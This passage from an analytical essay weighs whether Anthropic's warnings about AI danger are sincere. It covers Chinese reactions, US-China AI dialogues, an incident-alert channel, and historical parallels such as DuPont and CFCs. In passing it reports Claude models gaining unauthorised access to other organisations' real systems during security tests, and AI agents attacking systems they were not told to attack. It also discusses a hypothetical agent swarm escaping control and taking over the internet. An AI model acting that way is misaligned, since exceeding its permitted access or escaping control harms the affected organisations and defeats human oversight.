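Most of the evidence of self-improvement comes from the companies themselves, and outsiders have to trust their choice of what to publish. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The outside evaluators should reduce this problem for American readers, but they help a Chinese developer less because it has no evaluator of its own at these companies.

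Anthropic has also made checking harder for Chinese companies. Testifying to the Senate on its behalf, Chhabra (2025) explained that since September 2025 it has denied its models to users in China and to any company with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it is based. Anthropic has security reasons for this, and it accuses Chinese laboratories of copying American models by collecting their answers in bulk. But the rule also prevents Chinese safety researchers from openly testing even the models that Anthropic sells to everyone else. Chinese developers can look for the same behaviour in their own agents, which is probably the best check they have.

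### Did the warnings begin before the rivals came close?

Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed. In June 2026, he recalled that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought future AI might help produce biological weapons or even threaten humanity by misbehaving on its own. For much of that time, China had no company near the frontier. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models and that one Chinese company had now joined them. He had been tracking DeepSeek for more than a year by then, but the warnings about danger began well before he started tracking it.

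The demands changed more than the warnings did.

| When | What Amodei or Anthropic asked for |
|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Disclosure of safety procedures, tests and incidents |
| Early 2025, after DeepSeek's releases | Export controls, now "even more existentially important" |
| May 2026 | Tighter controls, for a lead of 12 to 24 months |
| June 2026 | Compulsory testing and power to block releases |
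| September 2026 | Slower improvement of AI capabilities |
| November 2026 | Power to block training, and a legal speed limit on self-improvement |

Amodei saw no use for a slowdown in 2023, when other people were asking for one. He thinks the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argued, are far more informative, so an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This explanation is plausible, but it also suits his company, which spent the intervening years catching up with OpenAI.

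According to Karpf, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI by September 2026 and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. The call for a slowdown came when Anthropic had a lead over its American competitors, but also just after the Hugging Face attack, so the timing fits both an attempt to protect that lead and a response to the attack.

It fits fear of Chinese competition less well. In May, Anthropic thought that America's lead in computing power was growing, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind. The published estimates don't support the idea that Amodei called for a slowdown because China was about to overtake his company. But the call for tighter chip controls did grow more urgent when a Chinese company came close.

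### Would the demands make sense if the danger were small?

Someone who thought AI would never escape human control could still support the chip controls. In *2028*, Anthropic defended them mainly by arguing that China's government could use advanced AI to repress its citizens, strengthen its army and hack foreign networks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found the same approach in Amodei's June essay, in which democracies use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. A rival can therefore learn almost nothing from Anthropic's support for the controls about how likely the company thinks a loss of control is.

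A slowdown shared by American companies is harder to interpret, since the leading company might want one just to stay ahead. But some of Amodei's other demands would be strange coming from a company that thought the danger was small. He wants a government that can stop his company's training runs, outside evaluators free to publish embarrassing findings, and states free to pass stricter laws than Congress. A large company can sometimes use regulation to burden smaller competitors, but it would normally prefer one national law and some protection from lawsuits, both of which Amodei argued against.

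Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks the demands contradict each other if the danger is large. He asks why, if AI may soon escape human control, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it after gaining an overwhelming advantage.

Amodei answers that a comfortable lead lets a developer be careful. The race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues partly supports him, because in its most decisive version the chance of safe use is the leader's lead divided by the enmity between the two sides. But chip controls that widen the lead may also increase the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the chance is 50%, and it would still be 50% if the controls raised the lead to 0.45 and the enmity to 0.9. Whether a bigger American lead makes AI safer therefore depends partly on how much the controls anger China, and Amodei's case would be stronger if he had addressed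 this.

He thinks a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but he concedes that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

### Outside assessments

Amodei wrote in November that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small". He would be unlikely to write that if Anthropic simply made everything about AI sound as frightening as possible. His confidence is consistent with his alarm because he thinks the right choices include slowing down.

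Anthropic could still exaggerate more selectively, by overstating the danger of AI in general to slow its rivals while understating the danger of its own models to reassure customers and regulators.

Anthropic decides what goes into its safety reports, so people who read only the reports can't rule this out. An evaluator inside the company could compare the reports with the fuller record. If that record were more alarming, Anthropic would be understating the danger of its models, not exaggerating it.

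In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times. METR found that AI help nearly doubled the speed of improvement. This supports the part of Amodei's warning about acceleration, though a doubling is far less than AI building its successors unaided. In December, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's newest models could break into well-protected simulated company networks on their own.

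### Motive and danger

Anthropic's policy papers make clear that the company gains if China heeds the calls to slow down. Whether it would gain from a slowdown among American companies is less certain, because that depends on what form the slowdown takes and who else joins.

Nobody has shown that Amodei and his colleagues exaggerate the danger. That would take evidence that they privately believe in less danger than they describe, and most of the public evidence points the other way. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the employee statement, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger and several other employees publicly supported him while still working there. If Anthropic had invented the danger as a sales pitch, it would not want its staff to accuse it of causing that danger.

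A Chinese analyst could roughly weigh each piece of evidence. Suppose she starts by putting the chance that Anthropic means what it writes at 50%, and thinks a sincere company would be 60% likely to delay its training by six weeks and an insincere one 30% likely. The delay should raise her estimate to 67%. The call for chip controls should not change it, since she would expect either kind of company to make that call. She might reasonably lower her estimate on learning that Anthropic waits 14 days when its head recommends at least 60, although a sincere company under pressure from competitors and investors might do the same.

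A sincere warning can still be wrong, and the evidence for this danger is uneven. AI agents have attacked real systems that nobody told them to attack, and the most capable models are now good at hacking. AI is also speeding up its own development. It is much less certain that these trends will combine into a swarm that takes over the internet by September 2027, and the claim that such a takeover could lead to human extinction rests mainly on expert judgment. Amodei predicted only what a swarm could be capable of, so a year without a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong. Someone would have to test the most capable unreleased models to check his prediction, and no Chinese developer can test Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

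## How Chinese commentators and officials read American AI warnings

Chinese readers couldn't test Anthropic's models, but they could ask what Anthropic would gain if China believed its warnings. Global Times raised that question within a day of Amodei's first essay. In a 13 September editorial, it called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI, ABC News reported.

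A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, that is, to train their own models on the American models' answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and accused the United States of seeking to monopolise the AI industry. Amodei also wanted Washington to crack down on distillation, so Beijing probably saw his essay as part of the same campaign.

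### The case for suspicion

Three days after the editorial, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, gathered Chinese experts who shared its view. Their argument has four premises:

1. American companies are losing their lead over Chinese ones.
2. They began to call for restraint as the gap closed.
3. The people who want restraint also want tighter controls on China's access to chips.
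4. Nobody expects the American companies to stop.

Some Chinese experts see American warnings about AI as a way to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a senior research fellow at the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments haven't yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

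Ma saw the warnings as a leader's way of putting pressure on its rivals, while Li saw them as a business's excuse for disappointing results. Li's account fits Anthropic poorly, since the company had just had two profitable quarters and had less need of an excuse than most.

Qi cited Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. She also quoted JPMorgan analysts, who thought the Chinese models released over the summer had come close to the American ones, though the United States still led.

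That was a reasonable thing to believe in September. But outsiders can compare only the models they have access to, so a Chinese trade expert could not have known how good the unreleased American models were. The time it takes to close a gap in scores also depends on how fast scores are rising. A 2.7% gap takes three months to close if the best score rises by 0.9% a month, and nine months if it rises by 0.3% a month. So the Stanford figure is compatible with Anthropic's estimate in May that American models were at least several months ahead.

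Ma argued that a leader wants everybody to slow down once it becomes harder to stay ahead. The timing fits, since Chinese models improved quickly over the summer. But alarming things were also happening inside the American companies, and Ma could have read about them in Global Times. Two days before Qi's article, the newspaper published Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, which listed recent disclosures. On 1 September OpenAI had announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. On 9 September Anthropic had reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests.

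The date is therefore weak evidence of the motive. A call for restraint in a quiet month, just as Chinese models were catching up, would have been more suspicious.

Amodei did ask for chip controls, as anyone can check, and this is the strongest part of the argument. Chen also cited a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as American companies could keep their lead over China. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Beijing would obviously ask what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's access to computing power.

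Amodei could answer her by describing what China would get in return, but he hasn't offered much. Still, his support for chip controls doesn't show that he is lying about the danger, since he would want them whether or not he believed his own warnings.

Ma predicted that no company would slow down. He was partly wrong even then, because OpenAI had already paused its frontier training once. He couldn't have known about the later delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he was right that neither company would stop altogether.

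American politicians had also given him reason for his prediction. House Speaker Mike Johnson had just rejected a moratorium on the grounds that it would give China the competitive edge. Even so, a company that keeps developing AI may believe its own warning. In Fudenberg and Koh's race models, companies that fully understand the danger keep racing because they expect their rivals to.

The premises make a good case that American companies would gain if China slowed down, but a weak case that those companies exaggerate the danger. None of the premises is about what AI systems can do, so they don't bear on whether the danger is real.

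### When every American position counts as containment

Qi's experts thought that the companies calling for a slowdown and the politicians refusing one both wanted to contain China. They had some evidence for this, since Trump, Johnson, Amodei and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had all said the United States should stay ahead.

A call for a slowdown and a refusal to slow down can't both be evidence that American AI policy is entirely about holding China back. Suppose a reader in Shanghai thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. If a call for a slowdown raises her estimate to 60%, a refusal should lower it. If either would raise her estimate to 60%, it should have been 60% already.

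Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, gave Qi a more psychological explanation. He thinks Americans assume other countries will treat them as they would treat others, so they expect whoever gets ahead to push them down. He added that no country could handle AI's challenges alone, which suggests he doesn't think the Americans made those challenges up.

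Chen's experts complained that Americans were neglecting the danger of AI in order to beat China, which was almost the opposite of Ma and Li's complaint that Americans were using the danger to slow China down. The same state newspaper published both complaints within three days. Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, thought Washington was so preoccupied with containing China that it might push safety and long-term risks aside. Chen herself argued that declaring a winner in the AI race wouldn't make the shared risks any less real.

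Both complaints might be fair, since they are mostly about different Americans. Sun Chenghao, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, has made a more cautious version of the argument, observing that the line between safety and advantage is blurring. His point is easier to defend than Ma's because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. For example, an official can restrict chips for both reasons without knowing which matters more to her.

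The experts in these two articles mostly study trade, telecoms or American politics. Their opinions on those subjects are useful, but they have no special knowledge of how AI models behave. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group and published the articles in its English edition. The articles are therefore good evidence of what the party is happy for foreigners to read, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous its leaders think AI is.

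### What Chinese readers saw before September

Chinese coverage of American warnings had been much friendlier outside the state media. Duff's *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined how mainland Chinese media covered four Western essays on advanced AI. Duff, a British diplomat, did the study during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

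| Essay | Main argument or subject | Chinese sources found |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | The United States should keep its dominance through a huge state AI project | 13 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| *AI 2027* | A scenario of a race between the United States and China | Over 20 |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei's account of the main risks and how to defend against them | Over 20 |

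Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the essay's claims. Duff found most of the coverage serious and sympathetic. AI Era, a popular WeChat account, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", though he was already one of the best-known American supporters of chip controls. A user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat when the front of their car has already gone over a cliff.

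Duff estimated that Chinese coverage of Amodei's essay reached more than a million readers, as did coverage of *AI 2027*. Little of it came from state media, although The Paper, a state outlet, covered both works, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Duff concluded that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about the most powerful forms of AI.

The study shows that the warnings reached a large Chinese audience without the hostility of the Global Times editorial. But a neutral summary doesn't imply agreement. An editor may translate an alarming essay because it will attract readers, and the study measured what people published, not what their readers came to believe.

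### The passages that editors removed

Rivalry between the United States and China was a central theme of all four essays, yet only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it. The share was 60% among sources discussing *AI 2027* and 18% among those discussing Amodei's essay. Writers who mentioned the rivalry nearly always did so in passing.

Some editors softened the warnings about China in Amodei's essay, and others cut them. One outlet replaced his discussion of the threat from China's government with a general one about misusing AI to seize power. A headhunting firm's translation changed the Chinese Communist Party to "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial publication, translated nearly the whole essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the party as a threat.

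The originals were freely accessible in China and some sources discussed the sensitive parts openly, so Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these choices. Editors may have feared the censors, or thought their readers cared more about the technology than about geopolitics. Either way, many Chinese readers received Amodei's warning without the passages that best revealed his interests.

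A reader of the edited essay may take Amodei for a disinterested expert and trust the warning more than she otherwise would. In the earlier example, a warning raised Birch's estimate of the danger from 20% to 69% if it came from such an expert, but only to 28% if it came from a competitor.

She could also easily lose her trust. If she later reads the full essay, or an editorial that quotes the missing paragraph, her estimate falls from 69% to 28%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. She may also feel that Amodei hid his motives from her, although a Chinese editor hid them. The September editorial may have had this effect on some readers, though others would have known Amodei's views for years.

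The cuts also raise a doubt about Duff's main finding, because the coverage may have been neutral only because the offensive parts were missing. His percentages imply that about 52 of the 61 sources were neutral and about 26 mentioned the rivalry, so at least 17 of those 26 mentioned it without taking a side. The cuts therefore can't explain all of the neutrality, though a passing mention of the rivalry is much milder than what Amodei wrote.

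Duff published his study in May 2026, before the employees' statement in July, Amodei's call for a slowdown in September and the foreign ministry's reply to it. Believing the earlier essays also required much less of Chinese readers, who could find a forecast of superintelligence fascinating and carry on as before. In September Amodei wrote that pacing frontier AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation, so believing him would now mean accepting constraints on China's own work. The state media had also taken a side by then, which may have made editors more careful about publishing a sympathetic summary. Repeating Duff's count for the September essay would show how much the coverage changed.

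### Chinese scientists who share the concern

Several prominent Chinese scientists had warned of severe risks long before this dispute. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, that asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May 2023 he and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

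In 2024 Zhang co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science*, with Western colleagues and with the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University. The article warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. In April 2026 Xue and Zeng took part in a panel on existential risk hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Duff found that a widely republished Chinese commentary on the event stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for an international treaty.

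These scientists' warnings deserve more weight in China than Amodei's do. The scientists have no obvious interest in an American lead, and Chinese companies would bear part of the burden if Beijing followed their advice. But they aren't completely independent, since much of what they know about the most advanced models comes from American companies. The Soviet simulations of nuclear winter had a similar weakness, because they relied on American estimates of the smoke. Statements from a few famous professors also don't show how common their view is among Chinese researchers.

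Other people in Chinese technology rejected the 2023 letter. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, argued that failing to develop AI would be the greatest insecurity. The pause would have held back OpenAI first and given Chinese companies time to catch up, so he should have liked it if he cared only about who would gain. Some Chinese resistance to a slowdown apparently comes from a belief in development rather than any calculation about the American lead.

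### Reasons to refuse that don't depend on a plot

Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, made a similar argument at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. "Development is paramount," he told the audience, and he opposed restrictions that would hinder it "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulators to focus on making AI systems trustworthy.

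Gao's objection is about priorities, and it would apply even if Amodei were completely sincere. Because Gao sits on the advisory committee, his words are better evidence of Chinese policy than Ma's, though an adviser doesn't speak for the government.

Chinese researchers also prefer targeted safeguards to a general slowdown, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). They may still take the danger fairly seriously. Safeguards require less sacrifice than a long pause, so someone who half believes Amodei might well choose them.

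Eric Xu, the chairman of Huawei, which makes AI chips, argued that Chinese laboratories should build faster because they cannot yet see the risks that American ones report (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). A researcher at Oxford agreed that Chinese laboratories cannot see these risks yet.

Xu's premise may well be right, since a fault that appears only in very capable models won't appear in weaker ones. But it is hard to reconcile with the Global Times claim that the Chinese have almost caught up. Chinese models could score nearly as well on standard tests and still lag at the kind of work in which the alarming behaviour appears. In that case, Qi's 2.7% would be a poor measure of the lead that matters here.

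Xu's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, however. If a developer can see the danger only once its own models are dangerous, hurrying to that point may be a bad idea. Huawei also sells chips to Chinese AI developers and gains when they build faster, so anyone who discounts Amodei's alarm because of Anthropic's interests has the same reason to discount Xu's reassurance.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expected Beijing to refuse a pause shaped by American companies because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He thought China was "definitely not receptive" to the idea. A government could believe the warnings and still refuse to let foreign companies decide how fast its industry develops. Su is an outside analyst, so his account of Beijing's view is an interpretation,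 not an official position.

These objections call for different answers.

| Objection to a slowdown | Who raised it | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The Americans only want to keep their lead | Ma and Li | Restraint that costs American companies part of their lead, or looser chip controls |
| Chinese developers can't see the danger | Xu | Tests that they can run on their own models |
| Development matters more | Gao | Safeguards that leave development mostly alone, or evidence that an accident would set it back further |
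| American companies shouldn't set the terms | Su, describing Beijing's view | Rules that both governments negotiate and both obey |

An American who interprets all four reactions as disbelief might issue a more frightening warning. That would not address the chip controls or who sets the terms, and it would make Ma's theory more plausible to Chinese readers.

### What Chinese officials say about the danger

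Chinese officials have also issued warnings about AI. Rao reported that the minister of state security described six risks in September, including one to the security of China's political regime. The minister also wanted China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks.

This shows that fear of AI is respectable in Beijing, but it doesn't confirm Amodei's warning. A chatbot that spread forbidden political ideas could threaten the regime without escaping human control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese and American officials can agree on the need for AI *anquan* while worrying about different things. The minister also has a motive to exaggerate, because his ministry gains importance when the country seems threatened. Chinese readers who accept Ma and Li's reasoning about Anthropic should suspect him too.

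Regulation is somewhat better evidence. The News International reported that Beijing quietly released an updated AI risk framework while rejecting the American plan. The September 2025 version already included preventing a loss of control among its principles. Chinese officials wrote these frameworks for their own developers, so they had less reason to invent a danger to impress foreigners. But the frameworks are guidance, and following them is much easier for a company than pausing would be.

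The foreign ministry has mostly objected to confrontation and exclusion. In September its spokesperson Guo Jiakun combined his remark about fear-mongering with a call for all countries to develop AI together. Asked on 16 November about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries, his colleague Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Spokespeople deliver the government's public line, so their remarks reliably show the position China wants to be seen taking. As in the climate dispute, that position was more moderate than the popular charge of a Western plot.

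China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, went further towards the American position. In an interview with *Newsweek*, he warned against drawing an "iron curtain" around AI and wanted the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Xie evidently did not object in principle to restraint, provided that both countries applied it. But he was also addressing Americans whom China would like to persuade to relax their technology controls, and his offer does not commit China to anything until someone works out the details.

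### The talks between Washington and Beijing

During this newspaper debate, Chinese and American delegations discussed AI around their trade consultations in September, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xi Jinping visited the United States later that week. He and Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Xie called the talks during the visit "the first AI Dialogue", although officials from the two countries had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president.

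The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council wrote "AI" and "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

It isn't clear whether a separate round of the dialogue took place in November. Bessent had announced that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen that month would advance the dialogue, and the two presidents discussed AI there on 19 November. But on 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November.

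In Shenzhen, the presidents reversed the roles that Global Times had assigned. Xi urged the two countries to work together on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A country that trails in AI has something to gain from rules that bind the leader, so Xi's appeal was as self-serving as Amodei's. His appeal also contradicts the idea that Beijing regards loss of control as an American invention.

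The clearest result was about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise was probably easier to agree on because neither side has to slow its AI research to keep it, but a rival would find it very hard to check.

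American actions that week also gave suspicious readers more reason for suspicion. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent thought the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He considered the military agreement unrelated to this competition, which a reader who agreed with Ma would have found hard to believe.

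China's willingness to talk is only modest evidence that it believes the American warnings, because talking commits it to little and has other benefits. On 28 September Guo described the AI dialogue as part of building a stable relationship between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Beijing might attend for the sake of that relationship even if it believed none of Amodei's warnings.

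### Why an incident alert may be easier to believe

The incident channel avoids some of the problems that make a call for a slowdown suspect. Bessent wants each side to be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models. A government that sends such an alert has to admit that one of its companies has failed, and this embarrassment discourages it from inventing incidents. The other side can often check part of the account, for example by looking for the escaped agents on its own networks. The alert also doesn't oblige the receiver to stop developing AI, so the sender has less to gain from a false one.

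Suppose an American company loses control of a swarm of agents that starts breaking into servers around the world. If American officials tell Beijing at once which weakness the agents exploit, Chinese engineers can find and fix it within hours. They can check the warning by looking at their own servers, without having to decide whether the Americans are sincere about the long-term danger. If the attack is there, they will have a reason to take the next alert seriously.

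The channel could still fail. By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If officials report every minor fault, their counterparts may stop paying attention, as the students did with the most alarmist frost forecasts. Reporting only disasters would leave the two sides with no record of smaller alerts to build trust on. An alert also reveals what the sender's AI systems can do. In Ding's model of warnings between laboratories, that is enough to make a leader hide some of its proven hazards, and a government might do the same.

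Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri made a related proposal in Caixin, that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Shared tests would partly answer Xu, because a Chinese laboratory could run an American test on its own model without having to trust anyone in Washington or at Anthropic.

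A good result would reassure a Chinese laboratory only if the test worked on models like its own. American companies may be least willing to share the most informative tests, because those tests show what the newest models can do. But if a Chinese model failed such a test, its developers would have their own evidence of the danger, and American motives would matter much less.

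## The same suspicion inside the United States and between companies

Americans also accuse AI companies of using safety warnings against competitors. They usually say the company wants rules for the whole industry, including itself. It is easy to see how a company gains if only its rival has to pause, but less obvious how it gains from a rule that costs both of them money.

### How a company can profit from its own burden

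*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains that a company can profit from a cost it bears itself if the same cost hurts its competitors more. The paper compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive a competitor out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising a rival's costs requires no such loss, and it is profitable even if the rival stays in business. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts out competitors and costs the dominant company almost nothing.

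Suppose Alder and Birch each charge $100 a year for a chatbot, and a new law makes both run the same safety tests.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly cost of the tests | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost per subscriber | $2 | $20 |

Birch was barely covering its costs, so it raises its price to $120. Alder's customers now have a worse alternative, so Alder can charge $105 without losing any of them. It takes in $5 million more, spends $2 million on tests and ends up $3 million better off.

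If Alder could add only $1 to its price, the law would cost it $1 million. Under Salop and Scheffman's condition, the leader profits only if the price at which it can sell the same amount rises by more than its average cost. How much the price can rise depends on what else customers can buy. If they could switch to a free foreign model that the law doesn't cover, Alder could hardly raise its price.

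Alder's spending on the tests is therefore not a costly signal, since Alder comes out ahead even if the tests are useless. It would be one if small companies were exempt, because Alder would still pay $2 million, but Birch would go on charging $100 and Alder would have no reason to expect a higher price.

Companies that gain from a rule often have sincere allies. Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would get rid of costly rules.

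He also noticed that regulators like simple rules that apply to everyone, because they are easier to enforce and have "a false ring of fairness". The flat $2 million requirement is such a rule, so officials may write the version that helps Alder most even if they have no wish to help it.

A voter who discovers the bootleggers' support has good reason to read the law closely, since they may have influenced its details.

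### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that they destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, spent the next decade stressing how uncertain the science was. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), American producers lost about a fifth of the world market because of restrictions on CFCs in spray cans, while European companies kept selling CFCs.

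In 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. By then it was making little money from the most common ones. "You make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle," a DuPont manager later explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies would be able to make them, but customers had no reason to buy them until governments restricted the cheaper CFCs.

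European producers feared that DuPont had made a breakthrough with substitutes. They were partly right. DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the research in 1986, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005). But it had made only limited progress and still had years of development ahead.

The danger was real all the same. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes by September 1987, when governments agreed to halve CFC production. Six months later, an international panel found that ozone had already thinned over the populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere and that CFCs were the cause. The models behind the treaty had probably underestimated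 the damage.

Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont describes this as a voluntary decision based on the scientific consensus, and it did come more than two years before governments agreed on a full phase-out. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had chosen its course in 1986, with the profits from substitutes in mind. The evidence could have convinced DuPont's scientists, while the profits convinced its managers.

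A government that relied on DuPont's statements would have learned more about the company's product plans than about ozone, because DuPont changed its emphasis to suit its interests. It stressed scientific uncertainty while it depended on CFCs, and the risks of delay once it had committed to substitutes.

Some of those who resisted the warning were just as self-interested. Benedick's team found an official European Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Britain, which opposed serious controls, stopped paying for the Antarctic research that had found the ozone hole. American chemical manufacturers made up the difference because they wanted to know whether controls were necessary, though they hoped they were not.

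By his own account, Benedick told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, so that opponents couldn't use an exaggeration against them. The policy was sensible, because anyone who had caught the Americans overstating the danger in 1987 would have had a reason to doubt the much stronger evidence of 1988.

Congress later took back some of DuPont's gain by taxing windfall profits on the restricted chemicals and limiting some of the substitutes that DuPont had planned to sell. It did not need to decide why DuPont had changed its mind. Lawmakers who suspect an AI company's motives could likewise support the safeguard it asks for and remove the part that enriches it. But an AI slowdown would be harder to agree on than the end of CFCs, because DuPont had substitutes to sell for the same refrigerators, whereas a developer that waits has only its older models to sell.

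### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into passing rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, understood his core claim to be that talk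 of AI safety was just a commercial tactic.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California bill that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The bill exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also saw no sense in harming startups, since they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

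Sacks was right that Anthropic lobbies for rules and that a large company can afford them more easily than a small one. The exemption largely resolves this concern for startups, but less so for middle-sized competitors. A rule that cost $6 million a year to follow would take 1% of revenue at a company taking in $600 million, but less than 0.1% at Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. Publishing safety protocols probably costs too little to cripple either company.

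Amodei's statement also partly supports Sacks's side, since Amodei preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, as most large companies would. He argued only later that states should be free to go further than Congress.

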